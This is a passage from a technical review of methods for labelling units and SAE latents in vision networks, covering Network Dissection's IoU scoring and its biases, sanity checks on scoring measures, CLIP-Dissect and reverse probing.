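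A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is assigned the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that match at least one unit. Ten units that detect lamps therefore add one to the count. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

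The plotting script that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released counts differently, taking each unit's best match in every category, so one unit can count as both an object detector and a texture detector. Its overall total of "unique" detectors also adds up the ordinary counts, so ten units that detect lamps would add ten to the total instead of one. The script needs correcting before its totals can be compared.

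### A small example

Suppose a probe dataset has three photographs of 100 pixels each, all with object labels, and we want to score a unit against "sofa". To keep the numbers simple, we let the unit be active on more than 0.5% of the pixels.

| Photograph | Sofa pixels | Active pixels | Overlap | Combined area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 30 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Hotel lobby | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
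| Street | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 15 | 8 | 57 |

The IoU is 8/57, or 0.14. The unit easily passes the cut-off, although it misses one of the two sofas completely. The street photograph lowers the score because the unit is active where there is no sofa. A close-up of striped cloth with no object labels would not change the score.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient when the unit's active region and the concept are the same size, because only 7.7% of the active region has to overlap the concept. Even strong matches are far from perfect. Zhou and colleagues single out detectors for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, which for equal areas means an overlap of more than 40%.

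### The limit on large concepts

Let m be the share of the scored pixels on which a unit is active, and f the share that a concept covers. If f is larger than m, the overlap can be at most m, because the unit is not active anywhere else. The combined area is at least f. Therefore:

IoU ≤ m/f

The program scores colours on every image, so m is about 0.005. The limit falls to 0.04 when f is 0.125, so a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot pass, even for a unit that is active only on that colour.

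Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average. A unit's IoU with a colour of that size can be at most 0.055, and the unit would need about 74% of its active region on the colour to pass the cut-off. For a smaller concept, a much lower percentage could be enough.

IoU is also limited for very small concepts. If f is smaller than m, the IoU cannot exceed f/m, because the unit is active on 0.5% of positions even if the concept covers far less. Broden has about 32,300 images from the sources that label objects. An object that fills 5% of the picture in 100 of these images covers about 0.015% of the pixels in all 32,300. If the unit is active on 0.5% of those pixels, its IoU with the object is at most about 0.03.

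Textures and scenes are easier to match than colours, partly because each covers a smaller share of the pixels the program scores it on. The next table uses the average number of images per class and assumes the unit is active on 0.5% of the scored pixels.

| Average concept | Share of scored pixels it covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region that must be on the concept to pass |
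|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| Texture | 2.5% | 0.20 | 23% |
| Scene | 0.2% | 0.43 | 5.5% |

The assumption about m often fails for textures and scenes. A unit active only in Broden's texture close-ups has an m of 5.6% on those images. About 28% of Broden's images have scene labels, so the maximum for scenes is about 1.8%.

A higher m can make the test for textures very easy. If a unit is active only in the texture close-ups, it can pass the test for an average texture with about 5.5% of its active region on that texture, compared with 2.5% by chance. Since the program also picks the best of 47 textures, a unit that responds to close-ups in general could get a texture label because of a weak preference for one of them.

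Raw counts of detectors are therefore not comparable across levels. A layer with twenty texture detectors and two colour detectors may still encode colour as well as it encodes texture. Comparing two networks at the same level is safer because the concepts and images are the same, although m can still differ between units.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the share from 0.5% to as much as 4%, more units in an AlexNet received labels for colours and textures, as expected from the limit on IoU. Two units that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown" best at looser settings. Zhou and colleagues chose the strict setting because it brings out the specific things a unit responds to. But at 4%, the maximum IoU for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, and this higher limit must account for some of the change in labels.

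This limit comes more from the fixed share than from IoU itself. When a program can mark any number of pixels, large objects usually have the advantage because an error of a few pixels at the edge matters less for them, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out.

### Human ratings of the labels

Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places, but this figure is an average over very different levels. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the automatic label or one that people had written, and the raters did not know which. The test left out 62 of the layer's 256 units because raters had not accepted any human-written phrase for them.

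| Level | Units | Automatic labels accepted | Human-written labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 67% | 100% |
| Texture | 23 | 39% | 96% |
| Material | 8 | 75% | 100% |
| Part | 16 | 75% | 88% |
| Object | 114 | 75% | 90% |
| Scene | 21 | 86% | 81% |

For textures, the percentages correspond to 9 of 23 automatic labels and 22 of 23 human-written ones. People could describe what the patches had in common, but the automatic label usually failed to. Two possible reasons are the weak test for textures and the choice of only 47 texture words. Acceptance of texture labels was also low in the earlier layers, between 26% and 58%.

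The automatic labels did better only for scenes, and by a single unit. The material and colour figures also come from very few units, so the texture result is the only large gap between levels that deserves much weight.

We can check the cut-off against these ratings. A researcher who reports 23 texture detectors in this layer is including 14 whose labels people rejected. People also rejected about a quarter of the object labels.

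### Rotating the units

Network Dissection tests single units, which makes sense only if they are special. Bau and colleagues considered two possibilities. Concepts might match most directions in a layer's activation space, in which case a single unit would match them no better than a random mixture of units. Alternatively, training might have aligned some concepts with individual units.

A random rotation replaced each unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a mixture of all 256 and reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. This drop supports the second possibility, at least for this network. Partial rotations produced smaller drops.

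The limit on large concepts cannot explain the drop, because the rotated units were also active at 0.5% of positions, and the images and concepts were the same.

Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, with a larger drop for Places365, which had more to begin with. To check whether a network could still use the rotated activations, they kept the lower layers of a Places365 network fixed and retrained the top layers, once with a rotation in between and once without. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

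A unit can't be judged by its most active images alone. In one example, a rotated unit for "head" had highly consistent top patches and would probably have done well with human raters, but its IoU across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

### Concepts spread over several units

The rotation test shows that single units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but a well-chosen mixture may match them better than a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this in *Net2Vec* on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per unit in a layer, and used the weighted sum to predict either the concept's mask or whether an image contained the concept.

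In the last convolutional layer, the learned combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of the 682 concepts in the mask test and 88.1% of the 1,189 concepts in the image test. Most of the concepts for which it did worse had few training examples or, in the mask test, covered less than about 1% of the picture. For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best unit.

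Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of units in the combination. In the mask test, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the image test, performance stopped improving at around 50 units for most levels, but at only about 15 for scenes.

The mask test probably overstates how widely the network spreads its information about colours. Fong and Vedaldi kept the 0.5% threshold for each unit, but a combination can mark every pixel where any of its units is active. Eight units can cover up to 4% of the dataset, and 128 units can cover far more. A combination could therefore beat a single unit on a common colour just because it can mark more pixels. The image test uses each unit's average activation without a threshold, so it gives better evidence that concepts are spread over several units.

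Another problem with the mask test is that Fong and Vedaldi calculate IoU only on images that contain the concept, so a unit for "train" does not get a lower score for being active on buses in other photographs. In Fong and Vedaldi, *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, 26 images without a train activate the best single unit for "train" more strongly than any image with one. High scores in this test show that a unit or combination can outline a concept when it is present, but not that it responds only to that concept. The scores are also not comparable with those from Network Dissection.

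Adding up areas over many images can also hide images in which a unit misses the concept completely. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of zero on many of the photographs that contained the concept, often because no activation reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore showed examples across the range of scores as well as those with the highest activations. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from the combination of units were informative for most of these examples, while the single unit's masks made sense only for examples with higher scores.

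Thirteen units in the last convolutional layer also matched more than one concept with an IoU above 0.15. Unit 66 scored about 0.2 for each of "horse", "sheep" and "cow", and seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another unit matched "bicycle", "steering wheel", "labyrinth" and "swirly", which all involve curved or circular patterns. A unit with several labels may therefore encode one visual property that the dataset has no label for.

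### Average precision and linear probes

Average precision avoids the fixed threshold. It ranks all the patches by the unit's activation, from highest to lowest. For each patch that shows the concept, it takes the share of patches up to and including that one that show the concept. The score is the mean of these shares, and it is 1 if every patch with the concept ranks above every patch without it.

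If 200 of 1,000 patches are red and a unit ranks all the red ones first, its average precision is 1. With a threshold at the top 0.5%, only five patches are active, so the unit's IoU is 5/200, or 0.025, which is too low for Network Dissection to count it as a detector.

Raw average precision favours common concepts, because a random ranking scores about as high as the concept's base rate. That rate is 0.2 for red in this example, but 0.001 for a concept in one patch out of 1,000. Researchers who want to compare the difficulty of concepts therefore need a normalised version.

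Linear probes can combine all the units in a layer, so they are better suited to concepts that no single unit encodes. Researchers often report a probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on images with the concept and its accuracy on images without it. Guessing scores 50% for every concept, which makes common and rare concepts easier to compare. But a probe can have high balanced accuracy and still produce many false alarms.

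Suppose a probe correctly identifies 95% of the images with a concept and 95% of those without it. Its balanced accuracy is 95% however common the concept is. If half the images contain the concept, 95% of the probe's positive answers are correct, but if only 1% contain it, just 16% of them are.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that most activated the unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, its balanced accuracy was 91%. Yet about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else, because only 0.17% of all the images were monarchs. Raising the threshold to admit only the top 60 images removed nearly all the false alarms, but only 5% of the butterflies were above it.

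Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in their networks. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 images that most activated each unit, and for one unit, none of the 60 came from a bus class. They conclude that such units should not be called object detectors.

That conclusion depends partly on what "detector" means. An IoU of 0.04 is not evidence of reliable recognition. Gale and colleagues also tested the units on ImageNet's image-level labels, while the original scores came from masks in Broden. Still, their results are a good reason to report false alarms and misses alongside the number of detectors.

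### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring a label for a unit. They start with a unit that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". A score that uses only the active pictures cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because both labels fit all of them. A score that uses only the pictures matching the label cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", because every dog activates the unit, as does every cat. With two dogs and one cat among the six pictures, IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

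The missing labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random images until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by a small minimum amount for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations where the unit matched the concept perfectly.

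In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct label they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct unit-label pairs above incorrect ones. On this measure, guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Score | Units whose score fell with half the labels | Units whose score fell with twice the labels | Ranking of known labels |
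|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | nearly 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | nearly 100% | 0.81 |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | nearly 100% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 53% | nearly 100% | 0.76 |
| Share of active images that show the concept | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

The first two columns come from real networks. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it does. For average precision, balanced accuracy and AUC, the table gives what Oikarinen and colleagues call the "inverse" versions, which treat the concept's label as the truth and the unit as the classifier, as in the tests above.

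Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. This last score is a reversed form of average precision, in which the label predicts whether the unit is active. The usual form, in which the unit's activation predicts the label, was borderline because it passed in real networks but failed the simulation when half the images contained the concept. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077.

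Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept appears in few images, correct negatives dominate measures such as accuracy, so changing the positive labels barely affects the score. This insensitivity can be useful when the labels are incomplete. If annotators left half the wooden floors in a dataset unmarked, the balanced accuracy of a "wood" unit would hardly change, while its IoU would fall even though the unit was right.

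Correlation did best at ranking known labels, probably because it uses the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a threshold discards information and that no single threshold suits every unit. For IoU, they chose the threshold that worked best on a small set of units, so their result does not show that 0.5% is a good choice.

Each test compares a concept only with altered versions of itself, so passing these tests also does not make IoU comparable across concepts. With a fixed 0.5% threshold, the missing labels test can become very weak. For example, if a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels and a unit is active only on that colour, removing half the colour's labels at random roughly halves both the overlap and the combined area, so the IoU falls only from 0.055 to 0.052. If the colour and the active region were the same size, the IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5.

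*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still uses IoU over a whole dataset to score logical combinations of labels, such as "cat OR dog", which can describe units that respond to several things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) warns that longer combinations can raise the IoU artificially. It also considers scoring labels by how much of the active region they cover, but this favours large concepts, even when the active region is a tiny fraction of the concept's area.

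The sanity checks also suggest that the human ratings of AlexNet may overstate the share of correct labels. Raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so their answers correspond to the last row of the table. They could reject a label that did not fit those patches, but they could not notice one that was too broad.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three raters check one label for one unit on every image would cost about $600. They cut this to $0.72 by choosing the most informative images and using a statistical model to correct for raters' mistakes. The correction is needed because raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and for a rare concept that error rate would produce far more false positives than true positives.

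Several labelling methods were first scored with an image-text model in place of human raters, to decide which to include in the human study. Labels from Network Dissection had an average correlation of 0.12 with unit activations in a late layer of ResNet-50, and 0.03 in a late layer of a vision transformer. The best method that used a single concept per unit reached 0.24 in ResNet-50 and 0.30 in the transformer.

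The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection. Both models had learned ImageNet's classes, which include many animal species that Broden lacks. The transformer's activations came from its class token, which has no position, so the researchers had to fill each activation map with a single value. But even the best single labels correlated weakly with these units' activity and left most of its variation unexplained.

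## Suites without a merged label set

With Broden's merged list, a researcher can compare "striped" with "sofa" for the same unit. But merging mixes close-ups with street scenes and gives human legs and cat legs one label. To avoid this, researchers can keep the datasets separate and run the same test on each, or use trained models to label a single set of images with every concept.

### Six separate datasets in ConceptScope

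Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, built a tool for finding biases in image collections, such as a class of sea turtles photographed mostly on beaches. The tool is an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from a late layer of CLIP. To check that single latents respond to many kinds of concept, Choi and Lim ran the same test on six labelled datasets:

1. For each image, average every latent's activation over all the patches.
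2. For each concept, find the latent that best ranks training images with the concept above those without it. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is nearly the same as average precision.
3. Choose the activation threshold that gives the highest F1 score on the training images.
4. Measure F1 and AUPRC on the test images.

For comparison, the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT captioned each picture. A language model then classified each caption by whether it implied the concept.

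| Dataset | What the labels name | F1, best latent | AUPRC, best latent | F1, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | objects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DTD | textures | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Waterbirds | four backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| CelebA | hair, accessories and other face attributes | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| RAF-DB | seven facial emotions | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Stanford40 | 40 actions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
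| Average | | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The captions did worse partly because they used general words, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. The comparison therefore shows that latents are a better source of labels than captions, but not that LLaVA-NeXT fails to encode dots.

Choi and Lim report using 100 training images per class to choose the latents, but the training sets they list have only about 30 images per class for Caltech-101 and 80 for DTD. With so few examples and so many latents, the test may sometimes pick the wrong latent. This would lower the scores, because the test images are separate from the training images.

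They attribute the low scores for textures and emotions to CLIP's limited knowledge of specialised subjects. Gaps in DTD's labels may also lower the texture scores, and repeating the test with DTD's joint labels would show by how much.

The six datasets have only image-level labels in this test, so Choi and Lim separately checked whether latents activate in the right place. On the 150 main classes of ADE20K, the best latents had an average AUPRC of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT. The latents did particularly well on large regions such as lakes. Small objects were harder because the activation maps have only 16 by 16 cells.

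### The suite in *Beyond SAEs*

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different latents. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the results more repeatable. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the part of the SAE that computes latents in one step with a search for the best few latents for each token.

One paper used six datasets to check that the more repeatable latents still matched concepts well. Two of them, DTD and RAF-DB, are also in the ConceptScope suite. The others are ImageNet, SUN397, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Caltech-256 (objects).

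The researchers first divided each latent's activations by its typical value when active. For each category, they then compared each latent's average activation on 50 training images from that category with its average on images from other categories. They tested the latent with the largest difference, using its activation as the score, and also tested a classifier fitted to the top five latents. They measured both by AUPRC on the full validation or test set.

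This selection ignores the direction of the difference, so it can choose a latent that is less active on the category than on other images. Used alone, such a latent would rank the images backwards, but a classifier with five latents can correct this by giving it a negative weight. This may help explain why iSAE, one of the six existing types of SAE in the comparison, had an average score on CLIP of 0.24 with one latent and 0.50 with five.

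Among the largest SAEs, with 12,288 latents, ConSDL had the highest average on CLIP with one latent, 0.52. With five, it scored 0.55, slightly behind the best method's 0.57. On DINOv2, it scored 0.50 with five latents, lower than five of the six other methods. ConSDL therefore keeps most of the match with human categories, but it sometimes scores slightly lower than other methods.

The suite cannot detect the inconsistency between training runs that Choi and colleagues wanted to fix. When they matched latents between runs on CLIP, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.78 for ConSDL, where 1 means identical. Yet the Matryoshka SAEs' average score on the six datasets varied by only about 0.01 between runs. Different sets of latents can match human categories equally well, so a stable score does not mean that another run will produce the same latents.

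### What an average over datasets means

The next table gives five-latent scores for TopK, a common type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active for each token.

| Dataset | Categories | AUPRC on CLIP | AUPRC on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 objects | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 objects | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Food-101 | 101 dishes | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SUN397 | 397 scenes | 0.44 | 0.44 |
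| DTD | 47 textures | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| RAF-DB | 7 emotions | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Published average | | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two models have equal averages, but the latents for DINOv2 match textures better, and those for CLIP match emotions better.

Each dataset counts for one sixth of the average, however many categories it has, so one emotion has as much weight as 143 ImageNet categories. If all 1,808 categories counted equally, the scores would be about 0.44 for CLIP and 0.47 for DINOv2, mostly because of ImageNet. Neither weighting is right for every purpose. Weighting the datasets equally makes sense if they represent six equally important abilities, but Choi and colleagues chose them to cover diverse concepts, not to represent abilities in any particular proportion.

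The datasets also differ in difficulty, which Laina and colleagues raised in 2022 as an objection to averaging the accuracy of separate linear probes. ImageNet and Caltech-256 both test objects, but their scores on CLIP differ by 0.40, a larger gap than the one between textures and scenes. ImageNet's many dog breeds probably contribute, since a latent that responds to all dogs cannot pick out one breed. An "object score" therefore depends heavily on how finely the dataset divides objects.

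Chance levels differ too. A random ranking would score about 0.14 on average for seven emotions, but 0.001 for ImageNet's categories. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1 lowers DINOv2's emotion score from 0.40 to 0.30 but hardly changes its ImageNet score.

A dataset can also be of little use for comparing methods. With one latent on CLIP, four types of SAE all scored 0.48 on DTD, although their ImageNet scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.42. DTD may be too small, or its labels too incomplete, to show a difference.

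### Levels that the separate datasets leave out

Neither suite has labels for parts, materials or colours. ConceptScope also has no proper scene dataset, since Waterbirds has only four backgrounds. Materials would be easy to add, because the Flickr Material Database has the same number of photographs for each material. Parts would be harder, because the test would need masks and a score for each patch.

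Keeping the datasets separate fixes one of Broden's main problems. The negative examples for "striped" are then other close-ups from DTD, so a latent that responds to close-ups in general will not score well.

But these tests start with a concept and look for a matching latent. The same latent could be the best match for both "dotted" in DTD and a dish in Food-101, and the scores would not show which it encodes. To find out, researchers would also need to test the chosen latents on the other datasets.

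The June 2026 study of bird images by Klotz and colleagues used labels that combine a pattern with a part, combinations that neither suite tests. When pictures were edited to change only the labelled property, the SAEs that matched labels best did not always respond best. The suites above measure only the match with labels, so they could favour an SAE whose latents respond to a concept's usual surroundings.

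### Labels from a segmentation model

In their 2020 version of Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues labeled images with a trained network, Xiao and colleagues' UPerNet, instead of combining human labels. This let them test units on validation photographs from Places365, which have no masks.

UPerNet and a table of colour names supplied labels for 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but none for textures or scenes. The researchers created 1,340 of the parts by dividing the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so most were not parts in the usual sense. A unit that matches the top half of a car may encode windows, roofs or something else.

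The 2020 version also raised the share of positions where each unit counts as active from 0.5% to 1% but kept the IoU cut-off at 0.04, which makes common concepts easier to match. For a colour that covers one eleventh of the pixels, a unit now passes if at least 39% of its active region falls on the colour, down from 74%. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to classify places, units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These counts are not comparable with the 2017 results because the images, concepts and threshold all changed.

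UPerNet's labels are often inaccurate. Bau and colleagues report an average IoU with human labels of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If UPerNet were equally accurate on the test photographs, a unit that perfectly marked the true area of an average object would have an IoU of only about 0.23 with UPerNet's labels. That is far above the cut-off, but the unit would look much less precise than it is. For a poorly labelled class, a perfect unit might not pass.

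### Switching units off

Bau and colleagues then tested what the units do by setting them to zero, as in the ski resort example near the start. They did this for all 365 kinds of place. For each kind, they used training images to find the 20 units whose removal did the most harm, and validation images to measure the effect of removing all 20 together.

Without those 20 units, the network's accuracy at telling that kind of place from the others fell to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The network therefore relied mainly on a small group of units to recognize each kind of place. Units that were important for many kinds of place also tended to match the concept labels better.

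These experiments are good evidence that the network uses the units, but not that the units are labelled correctly. If a unit labelled "snow" actually responded to any large white area, removing it could still make ski resorts harder to recognise.

Bau and colleagues also applied the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images from random numbers. Automatic labels have a clear advantage here because nobody has labelled the generated images. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, they found the 20 units that best matched trees and set them to zero. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. Switching on "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

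The same segmentation model chose the tree units and measured the loss of trees, so an error in how it recognises trees could affect both steps. A large error is unlikely, because people can see in the example pictures that the trees are gone.

### Reverse probing

Laina and colleagues wanted a single measure of how well a model's representation groups images in ways that people can describe. They tested models trained on ImageNet's photographs without its labels. They described the photographs by combining ImageNet's human labels with predictions from "expert" models trained on other datasets.

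| Group | Sources of the additional labels |
|---|---|
| Objects | Open Images (600 classes), COCO things (91) |
| Scenes | Places365 (365 classes), SUN Attributes (102 properties, such as natural or man-made) |
| Materials | MINC (23 classes), COCO stuff (91) |
| Textures and colours | DTD (47 classes), a table of colour names (11) |

A few more experts detected text, sentiment and photographic style, but none labelled parts. For every prediction, the researchers recorded whether the concept was present in the image and discarded its location.

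Reverse probing works in the opposite direction to a linear probe:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into 1,000 groups, so that images in the same group have similar activations.
2. A linear model learns to predict an image's group from its full list of labels.
3. On new images, the researchers measure how much the labels reduce the uncertainty about the group.

The quantity in the last step is the mutual information between the group G and the labels Y:

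I(G;Y) = H(G) − H(G|Y)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the group without the labels, and H(G|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Laina and colleagues estimate H(G|Y) from the linear model's prediction error. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can be too high but not too low, so the resulting information estimate is a lower bound. A more complex model might find a stronger relationship.

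The method can detect combinations that separate probes miss. Suppose a model puts red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles into four groups, but no straight line separates the red groups from the blue ones. A linear probe for "red" might do no better than guessing. In the reverse direction, an image's colour and shape together predict its group exactly.

The additional labels also explain some groups that ImageNet's labels cannot. For example, one model split pictures labelled "French horn" into two groups, and "person" was one of the labels that helped distinguish them.

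Laina and colleagues measured the effect of adding each kind of label to ImageNet's own. MoCo-v1, an early method for learning without labels, scored 47.7 out of 100 with ImageNet's labels alone. Adding labels for scenes or materials raised the score by 2.9 points, objects by 2.7, and textures and colours by 1.0. The later MoCo-v3 scored 67.7 with ImageNet's labels alone. Objects added 1.5 points, scenes 0.3 and materials 0.2, while textures and colours lowered the score by 0.4.

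Additional labels can't reduce the true amount of information, so that last drop must come from how the researchers estimated it. They conclude that MoCo-v3's representation has little in common with concepts beyond ImageNet's categories. For textures, however, the evidence is weak, because the expert was trained on DTD's close-ups and then assigned exactly one of 47 textures to each ordinary photograph. If most of those labels were wrong, textures would seem to add almost nothing even if MoCo-v3 represented them well.

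Laina and colleagues argue that errors by the experts are small compared with the noise in the relationship between concepts and representations. They give no measurement to support this, and they call the sentiment expert's predictions "somewhat unreliable". The texture result should therefore count for less than the object result, which has support from ImageNet's human labels and two large object datasets.

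### CLIP-Dissect

Expert models still have fixed lists of concepts. *CLIP dissect* presents a method, CLIP-Dissect, that can use any list of words and any collection of images, without labels. It has three steps:

1. CLIP converts every image and every word into a list of numbers, and the program calculates how well each image matches each word. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word.
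2. The program runs the same images through the network under test. For each unit, it averages the activation map to get one number per image.
3. The program compares the unit's numbers with each column of the table, and gives the unit the word that matches best.

Most of the experiments use the 20,000 most common English words as the word list. The images can come from ImageNet, Broden or elsewhere, because the method doesn't use their labels. It labeled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, and it can also be applied to transformers.

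The third step needs a measure of similarity. The one that worked best gives each image i a number m_i between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to the set of images that strongly activate the unit. If p_i is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for that image, the score is:

log ∏ [1 + m_i(p_i − 1)] − λ log p(t)

An image contributes p_i to the product if it certainly belongs to the set, and 1, which has no effect, if it certainly does not. For example, three images with m = 1, 0.5 and 0, and p = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, contribute 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the product is 0.64. The last term lowers the score of words that fit most images, such as "photo", and λ sets the size of the penalty.

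The CLIP-Dissect paper tested the method on the output units of a network trained on Places365. Each output unit stands for one of the network's classes, so its correct name is known. The test covered the 267 classes whose names also appear in Broden. With Broden's images and concept list, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of these units. Network Dissection found it for 44%, although it also used Broden's human labels.

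For a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name. The next table gives the scores from one language model. A higher score means a closer match.

| Method | Images | Word list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden's concepts | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
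| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |

CLIP-Dissect labeled output units nearly perfectly when the list of candidate labels contained the right answers and the images resembled the training data. For a unit inside the network, a researcher usually doesn't know what the list should contain. Output units should also be easier to label than most other units, because training forces them to represent named classes. The researchers judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and found that 65.5% were a good match.

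Averaging the activation map removes location information. As with image-level labels, the method can therefore name a unit after something that usually appears alongside what the unit encodes. *CLIP dissect* also reports that the method sometimes gives units labels that are too high-level, for example when the units respond to simple patterns.

### When the labelling model is wrong

If another model supplies the labels, its mistakes can look like properties of the model under test. For a rare concept, a labelling model with 95% balanced accuracy can produce as many false positives as the linear probe in the earlier example, so that only 16% of its positive labels are correct. A unit that detects the concept perfectly would then be active on only 16% of the images labelled with it, and a researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that the unit misses most examples.

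Random errors like these lower the scores of all units that detect the concept. Systematic errors can also rank units in the wrong order. If a segmentation model labels blue ceilings as sky, a unit that is active on any blue area near the top of a picture may score higher for "sky" than a unit that is active only on real sky.

Choi and Lim demonstrated a systematic error in CLIP. They cut albatrosses out of 100 photographs and pasted them onto pictures of the ocean or a forest. CLIP's average similarity with the word "albatross" was 0.281 for the ocean pictures and 0.252 for the forest pictures, although the birds were the same. When CLIP supplies the labels, a unit that encodes the ocean will therefore match "albatross" better than it should.

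The problem is harder to notice when the labels come from the model under test. Choi and Lim compared the activity of their SAE latents with CLIP's own similarity between images and class names, and found an average correlation of 0.71, which they treat as evidence that the latents respond to how strongly a concept is present. Their tests against human labels are better evidence, because the SAE was trained on CLIP's activations and both measurements in this comparison would include the same mistakes.

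Researchers can repeat a test with a different labelling model. Choi and Lim used three versions of CLIP, trained on different data, to decide whether each concept was essential to a class or only part of its context. The decisions agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also had GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT name the same latents from the five images that activated each one most, and the names were similar in meaning. But models trained on similar photographs and captions can make the same mistakes, and the naming test didn't include images that activated the latent only weakly.

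Human labels for even a few concepts are a stronger check. For example, Bau and colleagues found the airplane unit with UPerNet's labels but confirmed it with ImageNet's human labels. To check a whole set of labels, researchers could run the labelling model on photographs that people have labelled, report its accuracy for each concept, and leave out the concepts it often gets wrong. For eleven of the 47 textures in reverse probing, they could use the OpenSurfaces photographs that Cimpoi and colleagues labelled.

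## Which kinds of concept appear in which layers

In the usual account of a vision network, early layers encode colours and textures, and late layers encode objects and scenes. An AlexNet trained to name 205 kinds of place shows this shift clearly. From the human ratings of its units, Zhou and colleagues counted the confirmed human-written descriptions at each level:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
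|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

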